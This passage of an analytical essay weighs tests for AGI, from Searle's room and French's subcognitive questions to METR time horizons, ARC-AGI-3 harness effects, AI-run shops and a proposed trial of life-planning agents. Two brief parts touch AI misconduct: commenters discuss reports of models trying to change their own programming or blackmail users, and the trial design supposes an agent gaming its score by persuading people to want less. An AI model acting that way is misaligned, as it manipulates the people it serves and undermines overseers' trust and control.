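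A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle's supporters find that absurd, while his opponents say it only seems absurd because we imagine a thin rule book and a few slips of paper. Shieber thought Searle's argument rested on "an article of faith", that nothing could be intelligent if it merely manipulated symbols.

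Judging a claim about AGI doesn't require settling whether Searle's room understands. Searle grants that the room answers perfectly and denies only that it understands. If someone asks the room how to treat an infected wound and follows its advice, the wound will heal whether or not the room understood the question. The objection is serious if "general intelligence" includes understanding in Searle's sense, but it doesn't affect claims that use the term to mean broad ability.

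### What best explains the behaviour?

Maudlin's second objection, which applies to real machines, is that an inference to the best explanation should take account of everything we know. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell us that a pear grew on a tree. It would not be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making objects that merely look like pears, and that some of these might be on the shelf. People built language models to produce humanlike text, so humanlike text from them is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person.

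Maudlin's comparison is sound up to a point, but a shopper who doubts that a pear is real can cut it open or taste it. The comparison is a reason to use a harder test than a glance, and five minutes of small talk is not much harder. Something that also tasted like a pear and grew into a tree when planted would hardly be a fake, and Chen and colleagues' expert tier is closer to tasting the pear than small talk is.

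In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we do not fully know how the human mind works, but we do know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this prediction already explains the model's behaviour sufficiently, so we have no need to attribute intelligence to it. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

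No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does can be explained by its mechanism. The same would presumably be true of people if we understood the brain completely, and we would still call them intelligent. "It predicts text" also explains too little, because it applies equally to a model that gets a proof right and to one that gets it wrong. Leon Bergen told UC San Diego that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, and Vannacci concedes that the models' complexity makes it hard to retrace how they reach an answer.

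The other published reply has more evidence behind it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures are new to them, but nobody infers that they reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was stated in the material.

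That difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model's judgment. But the experimenters found it by observing the models' behaviour in carefully chosen cases, so it is evidence against short and careless tests of behaviour, not against testing behaviour in general.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue convincingly that Eugene Goostman exploited gullible judges and that developers can train a system on the benchmarks used to assess it. Their treatment of mathematics is less convincing. They set aside language models' proofs for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were deep. The models still had to find those proofs, although the problems' obscurity may mean that this was not very hard.

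### A test of human upbringing

All these objections hold that a machine could pass without being intelligent. French objected instead that a strict Turing test would exclude every machine that had not lived a human life, however intelligent it was.

His method uses what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people have without being aware of them. The questioner first puts a long list of these questions to a sample of the public. People rate from 0 to 10 how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a computer company, or of air-filled bags tied to the feet for crossing a swamp. They also judge how plausible banana splits are as medicine, or purses as weapons, and say whether holding a gulp of Coca-Cola in the mouth feels more like pins and needles in the foot or like cold water on the head.

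Nobody has learnt the answers to these questions, but people's answers follow a pattern. The questioner then gives the list to both witnesses and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the public's is human. A machine might guess a few of them correctly, but French thought that it could not match the whole pattern without years of experience of having a mouth and a foot that goes to sleep.

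French may have been wrong about what a machine can learn from text. Language models have read a great deal written by people with bodies, and questioners in San Diego rarely identified them by asking about human experience. But those questioners were chatting and did not compare the answers with a survey. Trying French's list on a current model would be easy and would show how much of a human upbringing a model can pick up from text.

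His broader point would survive even if a model matched the pattern perfectly. Whether someone likes "Flugblogs" as a company name has nothing to do with whether they can diagnose an illness or balance a budget. A test that depends on such preferences measures likeness to humans. Millar made a similar complaint in the 1970s, arguing that we should let Martians, or computers, display intelligence through behaviour that suits their own aims. Neither argument refutes Turing, since he offered his game only as a sufficient sign of thinking. But both make the test a poor way to decide whether a particular machine is AGI, because we could conclude almost nothing from a failure.

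In humans, at least, much of intelligence does not depend on conversation. Musser reports that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Such a person would fail a typed conversation test.

These patients can think without language, but their cases don't show that a machine could converse fluently without being able to reason. Still, if language and thought are separate faculties in people, we can't assume that a machine with one has the other. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models differ from us in this respect, because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separable. Even if he is right, how much reasoning a conversation reveals depends on the questions. Asking a model to find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument tests its reasoning more than asking about its weekend, which mostly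 tests its style.

### Five minutes of chat or a long examination

Some objections to a five-minute chat as a test would not apply if specialists in a dozen fields questioned a machine for several days, set it new problems and marked the quality of its answers. The machine would not have to pretend to be human.

| Objection | Five-minute chat | Long expert examination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judges are easy to fool | Applies | Mostly escapes, since experts check the answers |
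| Prepared replies and tricks can carry a conversation | Applies, above all to small talk | Escapes, if the problems are new |
| Judges respond to human manner instead of ability | Applies | Escapes, since the machine need not seem human |
| Good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence | Applies | Applies |
| Handling symbols is not understanding | Applies | Applies, but does not affect claims about ability |
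| Talking about work is not doing it | Applies | Applies |

Extra time would not achieve this by itself. If the experts still had to say which witness was human, they would have days to work through French's list, and a machine with every useful human ability could fail because of a question about banana splits. It would also have to hide anything it did better than a human could, as Turing's player did by giving a wrong answer to a sum. To measure general ability, the experts would have to judge how good the answers are rather than which witness is human, and the examination would then no longer be a Turing test.

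The strongest argument for conversation therefore supports typed questions and answers as a way to examine a mind much more than it supports passing for human as a test. GPT-4.5's success in San Diego is some evidence of ability, since ELIZA did far worse with the same kind of judges, but those judges rarely asked for anything difficult. A long examination could test the knowledge, reasoning and judgment that a machine can show in written answers, but not whether it would follow its own advice for a year, because the examiners would see only what it wrote.

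## What would planning a life require, and how close are current systems?

By December 2026, AI agents could finish many self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody appears to have shown that an agent can manage a person's money, work, health and relationships for a year. The closest real-world trials put agents in charge of small businesses, which have mostly lost money.

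### What a plan consists of

Researchers describe planning with a few ingredients, which McCarthy's trip to the airport already contained. The state is the set of relevant facts at a given moment. An action is possible in some states and changes the state in a way the planner can predict. The goal is a condition that the last state has to meet. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads there:

`s₀ → a₁ → s₁ → a₂ → s₂ → … → aₙ → sₙ, where sₙ meets the goal`

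Here s₀ is the starting state, a₁ is the first action and s₁ is the state the planner expects that action to produce. For the man who wants to retrain as a nurse, the starting state includes a job, a flat, some savings and no place on a course. He can accept a place only after a college has offered one. His goal is to be a qualified nurse who still has his flat. Finding a plan is hard because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 sequences.

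Events also differ from the forecast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes planning and execution as finding a path from the current state to a goal and adjusting it as new information appears. After each action, the planner compares the state it finds with the one it predicted. If the college offers the man a place in January instead of September, he needs a new plan that starts from his actual situation.

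### What carrying out a plan adds

A chatbot can write a good three-year plan for the nurse in a minute, including sensible advice about keeping records and allowing for emergencies. Following that advice takes abilities that writing the plan doesn't test.

An agent planning a life needs memory. If the landlord agrees in March to hold the rent until the following spring, the agent needs to remember this in November, when a letter arrives announcing an increase. It also has to know which of several hundred old messages still matter. The agent must also notice when something has gone wrong, and often the only sign is that nothing has happened. If it is waiting to hear about a grant application, it can't tell whether the office is still considering the application or has lost it until somebody rings to ask.

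Some choices can't be undone. The man can drop an evening class and take it up again, but if he resigns before the college confirms his place, he may not get his job back. A good planner therefore checks the resignation more carefully than the evening class, and puts it off while waiting does little harm. His aims also conflict, because the better hospital placement is in another city and his father is ill at home. Calculations about colleges and rents can't settle how much the placement is worth to him, so the agent has to ask him, or know him well enough to guess.

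### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake is enough to ruin the plan. If mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of getting through is

`0.99^100 ≈ 0.37`

So an agent that is right 99% of the time would fail in almost two attempts out of three. Now suppose it catches and repairs nine mistakes in every ten. Only one step in a thousand then goes wrong for good, and the chance rises to

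`0.999^100 ≈ 0.90`

| Steps in the plan | No mistakes caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its mistakes can attempt a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success. But a three-year plan with one consequential step a day has about 1,100 steps, so even that agent would fail more often than not.

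The model is crude. Most mistakes in ordinary life don't ruin anything. People get through careers despite being wrong far more often than once in a hundred decisions, because others notice their mistakes and most steps allow a second try. Mistakes also aren't really independent. An agent that has misread the terms of the grant will make the same mistake each time the grant comes up, and checking its own work won't help if it relies on the same misreading.

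### Does intelligence need goals of its own?

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, they concede that these models do not form independent goals or act unprompted as people do, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

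Will Conner, in the comments, thought this far too quick. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues had added that intelligence and autonomy are easy to confuse because people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but does not constitute intelligence. Conner answered that he was describing a necessary condition, as oxygen is necessary for fire without constituting it.

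The disagreement depends partly on whose life the system is planning. Suppose the nurse has a perfect oracle. Each morning he asks it what he should do that day, and it always gives the best answer. He will probably qualify and keep his flat. The oracle has done all the difficult thinking, and it would be odd to say it lacked the intelligence to plan his life. But it only answers when asked, so if he forgets to ask one morning, it won't tell him that the grant application closes at noon.

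A timer and a few lines of code could fill that gap by collecting his messages each morning, putting the question to the oracle and carrying out the reply. The combined system would act without prompting and set its own intermediate goals. Since such a simple addition turns the oracle into an agent, starting unprompted can't be what makes a system intelligent. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a system can manage a user's affairs without originating its own ultimate aims. Conner's condition is also right if "new goals" includes intermediate ones, such as finding a part-time course after the father falls ill, because an oracle that could not work out such goals would give bad answers.

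Real agents are far from the perfect oracle. A current model that gives excellent answers on the first day may give poor ones on the two-hundredth, after its records have grown long and muddled. Testing single answers would not reveal this decline.

The second sense of life planning strictly requires a system to choose and pursue its own goals. An oracle doesn't do this, however good its answers are, and prompting it on a timer wouldn't change that, because somebody else has to write the prompt. If general intelligence requires this kind of planning, a system could not demonstrate it by managing a household, however competently. But Conner's argument doesn't establish so strong a requirement. A person who adopted all their ambitions from their parents could still be generally intelligent.

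Another commenter at Daily Nous asked whether models had shown agency in experiments where they apparently tried to change their own programming or blackmail their users. A third replied that they knew of credulous press reports but not of any such experiments, and that the models were following instructions to act as conversation partners and had produced text to match. The exchange shows why it is hard to test whether a system has its own goals, since a model told to choose its own projects is still following an instruction. Better evidence would be a project that nobody suggested, that the system returned to over months, and that it kept or gave up for reasons related to what it had learned.

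### Tests based on doing a job

Two people have each proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of work. Both tests use the first sense of planning, in which someone else sets the goal.

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He repeated the idea in January 2026. The system would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thought the main obstacles were achieving reliable memory and hierarchical planning, which means coordinating many goals and sub-goals toward one end. In July 2023 he thought a system that could pass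 might be as little as two years away.

He proposed this to test what a machine could do, not whether it was intelligent, and he called a system that passed "artificial capable intelligence", a stage on the way to AGI. Failing would be weak evidence against AGI, because most capable people could not turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. A single success would also be weak evidence for it. If a thousand agents each bet their $100,000 on one fashionable product, a few might get rich by luck. The instruction is also ambiguous, since a business can take $1 million in sales and still lose money. A fairer version would give the same sum to many agents and many experienced human sellers, and compare their profits.

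In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposes the Turing-AGI Test. The subject, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work that the subject has not seen in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

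Ng kept the judge's freedom to ask for anything, which he valued in Turing's design. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions, but they can't tune for a job the judge has just made up. He dropped the requirement that the machine pretend to be human, noting that in the Loebner Prize contests, imitating typing errors perhaps did more than intelligence to fool the judges.

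Ng's test covers learning on the job and responding to correction, which the nurse's agent would need, but it doesn't test performance over months. A call-centre operator can do good work for four days without remembering anything from last spring, and the job involves no decisions like choosing between a career and a sick parent. The test shows whether a machine would make a good temporary employee, which covers much of what the public means by AGI but little of what running a life requires.

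### From stacking blocks to a day's work

In the early 2020s, the evidence suggested that language models could hardly plan. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues gave them the kind of puzzles that planning programs had solved for decades. In one, called Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of labelled blocks, moving one block at a time. A separate program checked whether each plan would work. In the group's 2023 results, the best model, GPT-4, produced plans that worked only about 12% of the time on average.

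The group then disguised the puzzles by renaming things, so that picking up a block became "attacking" it. The change makes no difference to a conventional planner, because the logic is identical. The models did far worse, which suggested that they had been recalling plans for stacking blocks rather than working them out. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, though it still failed most of those that needed twenty steps or more. Kambhampati's results fairly describe the models he tested but are a poor guide to those of 2026.

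Later work has measured planning through longer and more realistic tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. It introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human time for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. At the time, this was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

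The pace has since increased. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Long tasks are scarce, and researchers often have to guess how long a person would take to do them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on METR's earlier set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She said she did not take the specific number literally. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous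 analyst ErnestScribbler reran METR's calculation, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

A 27-hour horizon measures the amount of skilled labour in a task, not how long the task lasts by the calendar, so it doesn't show that an agent can look after something for 27 hours, let alone that it will soon manage a year. Running the nurse's affairs might take two hours a week, or about 300 hours over three years. Horizons would pass 300 hours in about a year at the current doubling time, but that wouldn't show that an agent could do this work, because the nurse's 300 hours come in hundreds of short sessions, some of them weeks apart, and the world changes in between. An agent could do well on METR's tasks without having to remember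 events from months earlier.

The tasks also come from a narrow field. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that its original tasks were all software engineering or research. Those suit AI training because a computer can often check whether the answer is right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks in the November update that call for judgment instead. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Most decisions in a life are similarly hard to score, and no program can check whether the nurse was right to go part-time. Kinniment and colleagues did, however, find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

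### When half the time is not enough

People would not trust an agent to pay their rent if it succeeded only half the time. METR therefore also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site asking why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% cut the length of independent work from 12 hours to 70 minutes. The essay presents this as a limit of GPT-6 Astra, but 12 hours is also Cotra's figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6, so the numbers may belong to that model.

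The drop is steeper than steady carelessness would produce. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, as in the 100-step example. If it has a 50% chance of getting through 12 hours, then the length it gets through 80% of the time is

`12 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours`

The reported figure is less than a third of that, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. It can complete some very long tasks and fails at some short ones however often it tries. If so, retrying or checking more carefully will fix fewer failures than the compounding example suggests. For the nurse's agent, an ordinary-looking letter that it mishandles every time would be a greater danger than errors building up over a long stretch of paperwork.

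Data from real offices look worse still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. The extrapolated horizon for 1 September 2026, at 80% success, was 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

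The most important of the objections Naam discusses to his comparison is that employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, whereas benchmark designers check that somebody can do each task. If one request in six were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 96% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would be very short. Naam was also criticizing the extrapolation more than METR's own measurements, since the 27 hours METR reported is for 50% success. Even so, his comparison is a reason to doubt that benchmark horizons carry over to messy work, and a household is messier to run than a research laboratory.

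Kelly Hong reached a similar result by a different method in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). She tried six models, including the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although the two models in her title rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

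### Unfamiliar games and ordinary software

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, tests planning with no preparation. People can solve every game. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the software around the model handled memory.

With ARC Prize's standard software, the model carried forward only the notes it saved. With the other version, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model kept its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compressed long histories to make them fit. The gap was even larger when the model did less reasoning.

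| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, again with a provider adapter.

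The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software (the "harness"), which is half right. The model chose the moves, but the software preserved the reasoning it needed to choose them well, much as a person plans better with a memory than with only their own notes. Anyone who hires an agent to run their affairs will be hiring the whole system, so the higher score is more relevant, provided the memory still works after a year.

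ARC Prize also counted actions, and Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. It recorded what it learned as compact logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. That is planning by the definition above, and the models that Kambhampati tested in 2023 showed little sign of it. But the games are small and reversible, and winning is the only aim. According to Huxiu's essay, the shorthand also doesn't last beyond the task, so the model can't build on it in the next one. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

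Results with ordinary software are lower. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported in September that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates desktop programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated workflows. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark. The nurse's agent would spend much of its time on work like this, filling in forms and moving figures from one program to another. If it failed at more than a quarter of desktop tasks, someone would have to check its work.

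One newer ability, asking for missing information, bears directly on life planning. Huxiu's essay describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who was changing careers asked for a job-search website. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered one, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user wanted to move into. A planner that recognizes which missing fact would ruin the plan and asks for it avoids a great deal of wasted work. The example comes from OpenAI's own edited demonstrations, so it shows that Astra can do this but not how often it does.

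### Agents in charge of a shop

The best evidence of how AI agents handle work that lasts months rather than hours comes from businesses they run. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that studies autonomous AI, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with the staff schedule and placed large orders for things the shop didn't need.

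Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, describe the shop as an experiment. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Backlund said they wanted to understand how AI models behave in situations that will be common in the future. Luna had forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely.

They were right. Huxiu's essay puts the loss at $62,000 in the first four months and mentions unpaid rent and leave that Luna approved without thinking. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited after five months, when the shop's monitors showed that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, a smaller loss over a longer period. The two figures may count different costs, since the reporter also wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running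 the AI. Either way, the shop was losing thousands of dollars a month.

A loss alone is weak evidence about whether Luna can plan, because many new shops lose money in their first months and no human manager ran a second shop with the same budget for comparison. The individual lapses are more informative, because they were failures to do things that carrying out a plan requires.

Luna's memory failed over a matter of months. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the time Luna dealt with the lateness, it had forgotten the policy it had written on it, and someone had to remind it. Luna also failed to learn from correction. It repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster, and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks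 quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost like running the shop alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

Reports disagree about how much Luna ran the shop. Good Morning America reported that the founders had handed over complete control, while the SFGate reporter thought that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey adds that the experiment highlighted how agents struggle to act without direct prompts. A timer could in principle supply the prompts, as with the oracle, but it couldn't pick out the morning when the agent should ask why a worker is late again.

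Other AI-run businesses have done no better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. *Week 2* (Tally, 2026) is a public log by an AI agent with $100 and sixty days to reach $10,000 in revenue. After two weeks, the agent had completed every scheduled work session but earned nothing.

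Tally's log does clearly show the agent revising a plan. When developer tools found no buyers, the agent compared 27 other ideas on criteria that included whether customers were already paying for such products. It then switched to selling visual effects for video games and built two packs in three days. The $10,000 target set by its owner did not change. Tally therefore formed new intermediate goals in response to a novel situation, as Conner required, but it still earned nothing in those two weeks.

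These agents had few customers and some odd handicaps. At Andon Market, a customer had to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna for a drink that the clerk could have sold directly. A better-designed shop might have broken even, but agents that were good at running a business would probably have noticed the handicaps and removed them.

### Money, health and travel

There is much less evidence about personal affairs. Researchers have tested whether models can draw up a plan. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, models had to write an itinerary of several days within a budget and other constraints, and GPT-4 met all of them in 0.6% of cases. Later models are far better at reasoning, but a benchmark of this kind ends when the itinerary is written, so it doesn't test whether a model can change the plan when the airline cancels a flight or the traveller breaks an ankle.

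Studies that follow a current agent for months while it manages a real person's finances, treatment or travel appear to be very rare, and none of the major agent evaluations described here does this. That is partly because it is hard to repeat months of someone's life under the same conditions, and a person could lose their home if the experiment failed. A company that ran such a service would know a lot about how well it worked, but would have little reason to publish its failures.

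The shops are only a partial substitute. A person has several aims and no single measure that combines them, whereas a business aims only for profit and can track its progress by its bank balance. But a person is usually present to correct the agent, and most households do not have to attract customers, so an agent might run a household adequately while still failing as a shopkeeper.

### A trial with real people

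A convincing trial would recruit, say, 450 people at a turning point, such as retraining, moving to another country or managing a newly diagnosed illness. The organisers would randomly assign each person to an AI agent, to a competent human adviser with the same powers and budget, or to managing alone, for two years. The agent could read messages, make bookings and spend up to a fixed sum, and it would have to start work without being asked. In both assisted groups, the participant would approve resignations, large payments and medical decisions. The organisers would record every time a person corrected the agent, so they could tell afterwards who was in charge.

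An interviewer who doesn't know which group a participant is in should ask every three months, and after any major event, what the participant now wants and how much each aim matters. The trial then judges each period by the aims the participant held during it. Scoring plans against the aims stated at the start would reward the wrong behaviour. When the nurse's father falls ill after eight months, an agent that ignores the illness and gets the nurse through the course on time would have a perfect score.

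Suppose that after the illness he gives half the weight to seeing his father. The table compares an agent that moves him to part-time study with one that keeps to the original plan.

| Aim | Weight | Achieved, revised plan | Achieved, original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing his father | 50 | 80% | 10% |
| Progress towards qualifying, at a pace he accepts | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping the flat | 20 | 100% | 100% |
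| Score out of 100 | | 90 | 55 |

If both agents scored 100 for the first eight months, their averages over the two years would be about 93 and 70.

With this method, an agent could easily score well, deliberately or not, by persuading people to want less. An agent that finds the nursing course hard to arrange might keep mentioning how pleasant his present job sounds until he agrees. The organisers should therefore compare how often, and in which direction, people's aims change in the three groups, and ask participants a year after the trial whether they still endorse the changes. If people with agents gave up difficult ambitions much more often than those with human advisers, and later regretted it, a high score would count against the agent.

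The trial should count irreversible harm separately, because a few ruined lives might barely change the average score. The agent would pass if its average score was about as good as the human advisers' and it caused serious harm no more often than they did. With 150 people in each group, the second condition would be hard to establish. If 10% of those with human advisers suffered serious harm, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points, and the trial could easily fail to detect that the agent had seriously harmed 14%. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would be less than three points.

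The agent would also go out of date. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and few people would still be interested in a result for the original model. The organisers could let the developer replace the model during the trial, as long as the new one took over the old one's records and commitments. A person who relies on an agent for years will go through several such replacements, and each new model will need access to earlier agreements, such as those with a landlord.

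## What would solving world-scale problems have to show?

By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, usually with people choosing the problem and steering the work. No AI system had, largely by itself, developed a working drug for a disease without a treatment and brought it to patients. Proofs and cures require different abilities, so it helps to separate those abilities before asking whether AGI needs them.

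### Five kinds of work

A team that sets out to cure a disease does at least five kinds of work, and each could have its own test.

| Part of the work | In the search for a drug | A separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Deciding which disease to attack, and at what point | Mix proposals from systems and from researchers, and have a panel fund the best without knowing their origin |
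| Producing a new idea | Thinking of a mechanism nobody has proposed | Withhold a known discovery and see whether the system makes it |
| Coordinating many workers | Keeping chemists, clinics and suppliers to one plan | Compare a thousand agents with one agent on the same total budget |
| Acting in the physical world | Making the compound and giving it to patients | Give the system a laboratory and count the experiments that work |
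| Judging success without an answer key | Deciding whether a small benefit is real and worth the side effects | Collect verdicts on unfinished projects and compare them with the outcomes |

Answer keys can be unreliable even in an exact subject like physics. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 were physics errors by the models. After the researchers fixed the flawed questions, scores as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. If specialists can write faulty answer keys for physics benchmarks, judging a project that has no answer key will be much harder.

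### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of the second ability, producing a new idea. The test, described in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein reached in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

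How much the test would show depends on the prompt. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed lift. A model trained to that date would start with both. If someone asked it for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, they would also have chosen the problem for it. In a harder version, the system would get the journals and have to work out for itself that gravity needed a new theory.

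Marking the result would be fairly easy. Astronomers of the time knew that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity predicts that figure. The judges could also compare the result with the finished theory, which nobody could do in 1915.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on several people's attempts at tests of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, producing sentences that imitated old physics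 books without connecting the phenomena.

Nick Levine and his colleagues trained a model on text with a 1930 cutoff, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some historical documents carry the wrong date, so later knowledge leaks into the training text. Anyone who claimed that a model had passed Hassabis's test would have to show that no misdated document had revealed the answer.

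These failures are weak evidence about the leading models. Far less text survives from before 1900 than today's models are trained on, so a model trained only on that older text will probably be worse at everything, not just at inventing physics.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the obstacle is deeper. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white and these beans came from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction infers a rule from many cases, such as concluding that all the beans in a bag are white after drawing many white ones. Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data for induction and could not have deduced his axioms, since deduction starts from axioms. In his view, language models could do the deductive part of Einstein's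 work but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that came before it.

An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives him some support. They showed many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws, to a model of orbital mechanics. According to 张, the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. One model's failure to find a simple common rule doesn't show that every language model must fail. Mullainathan himself called an AI's May 2026 disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture a real conceptual advance. He said it introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew together ideas already in the literature.

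### The ten tasks

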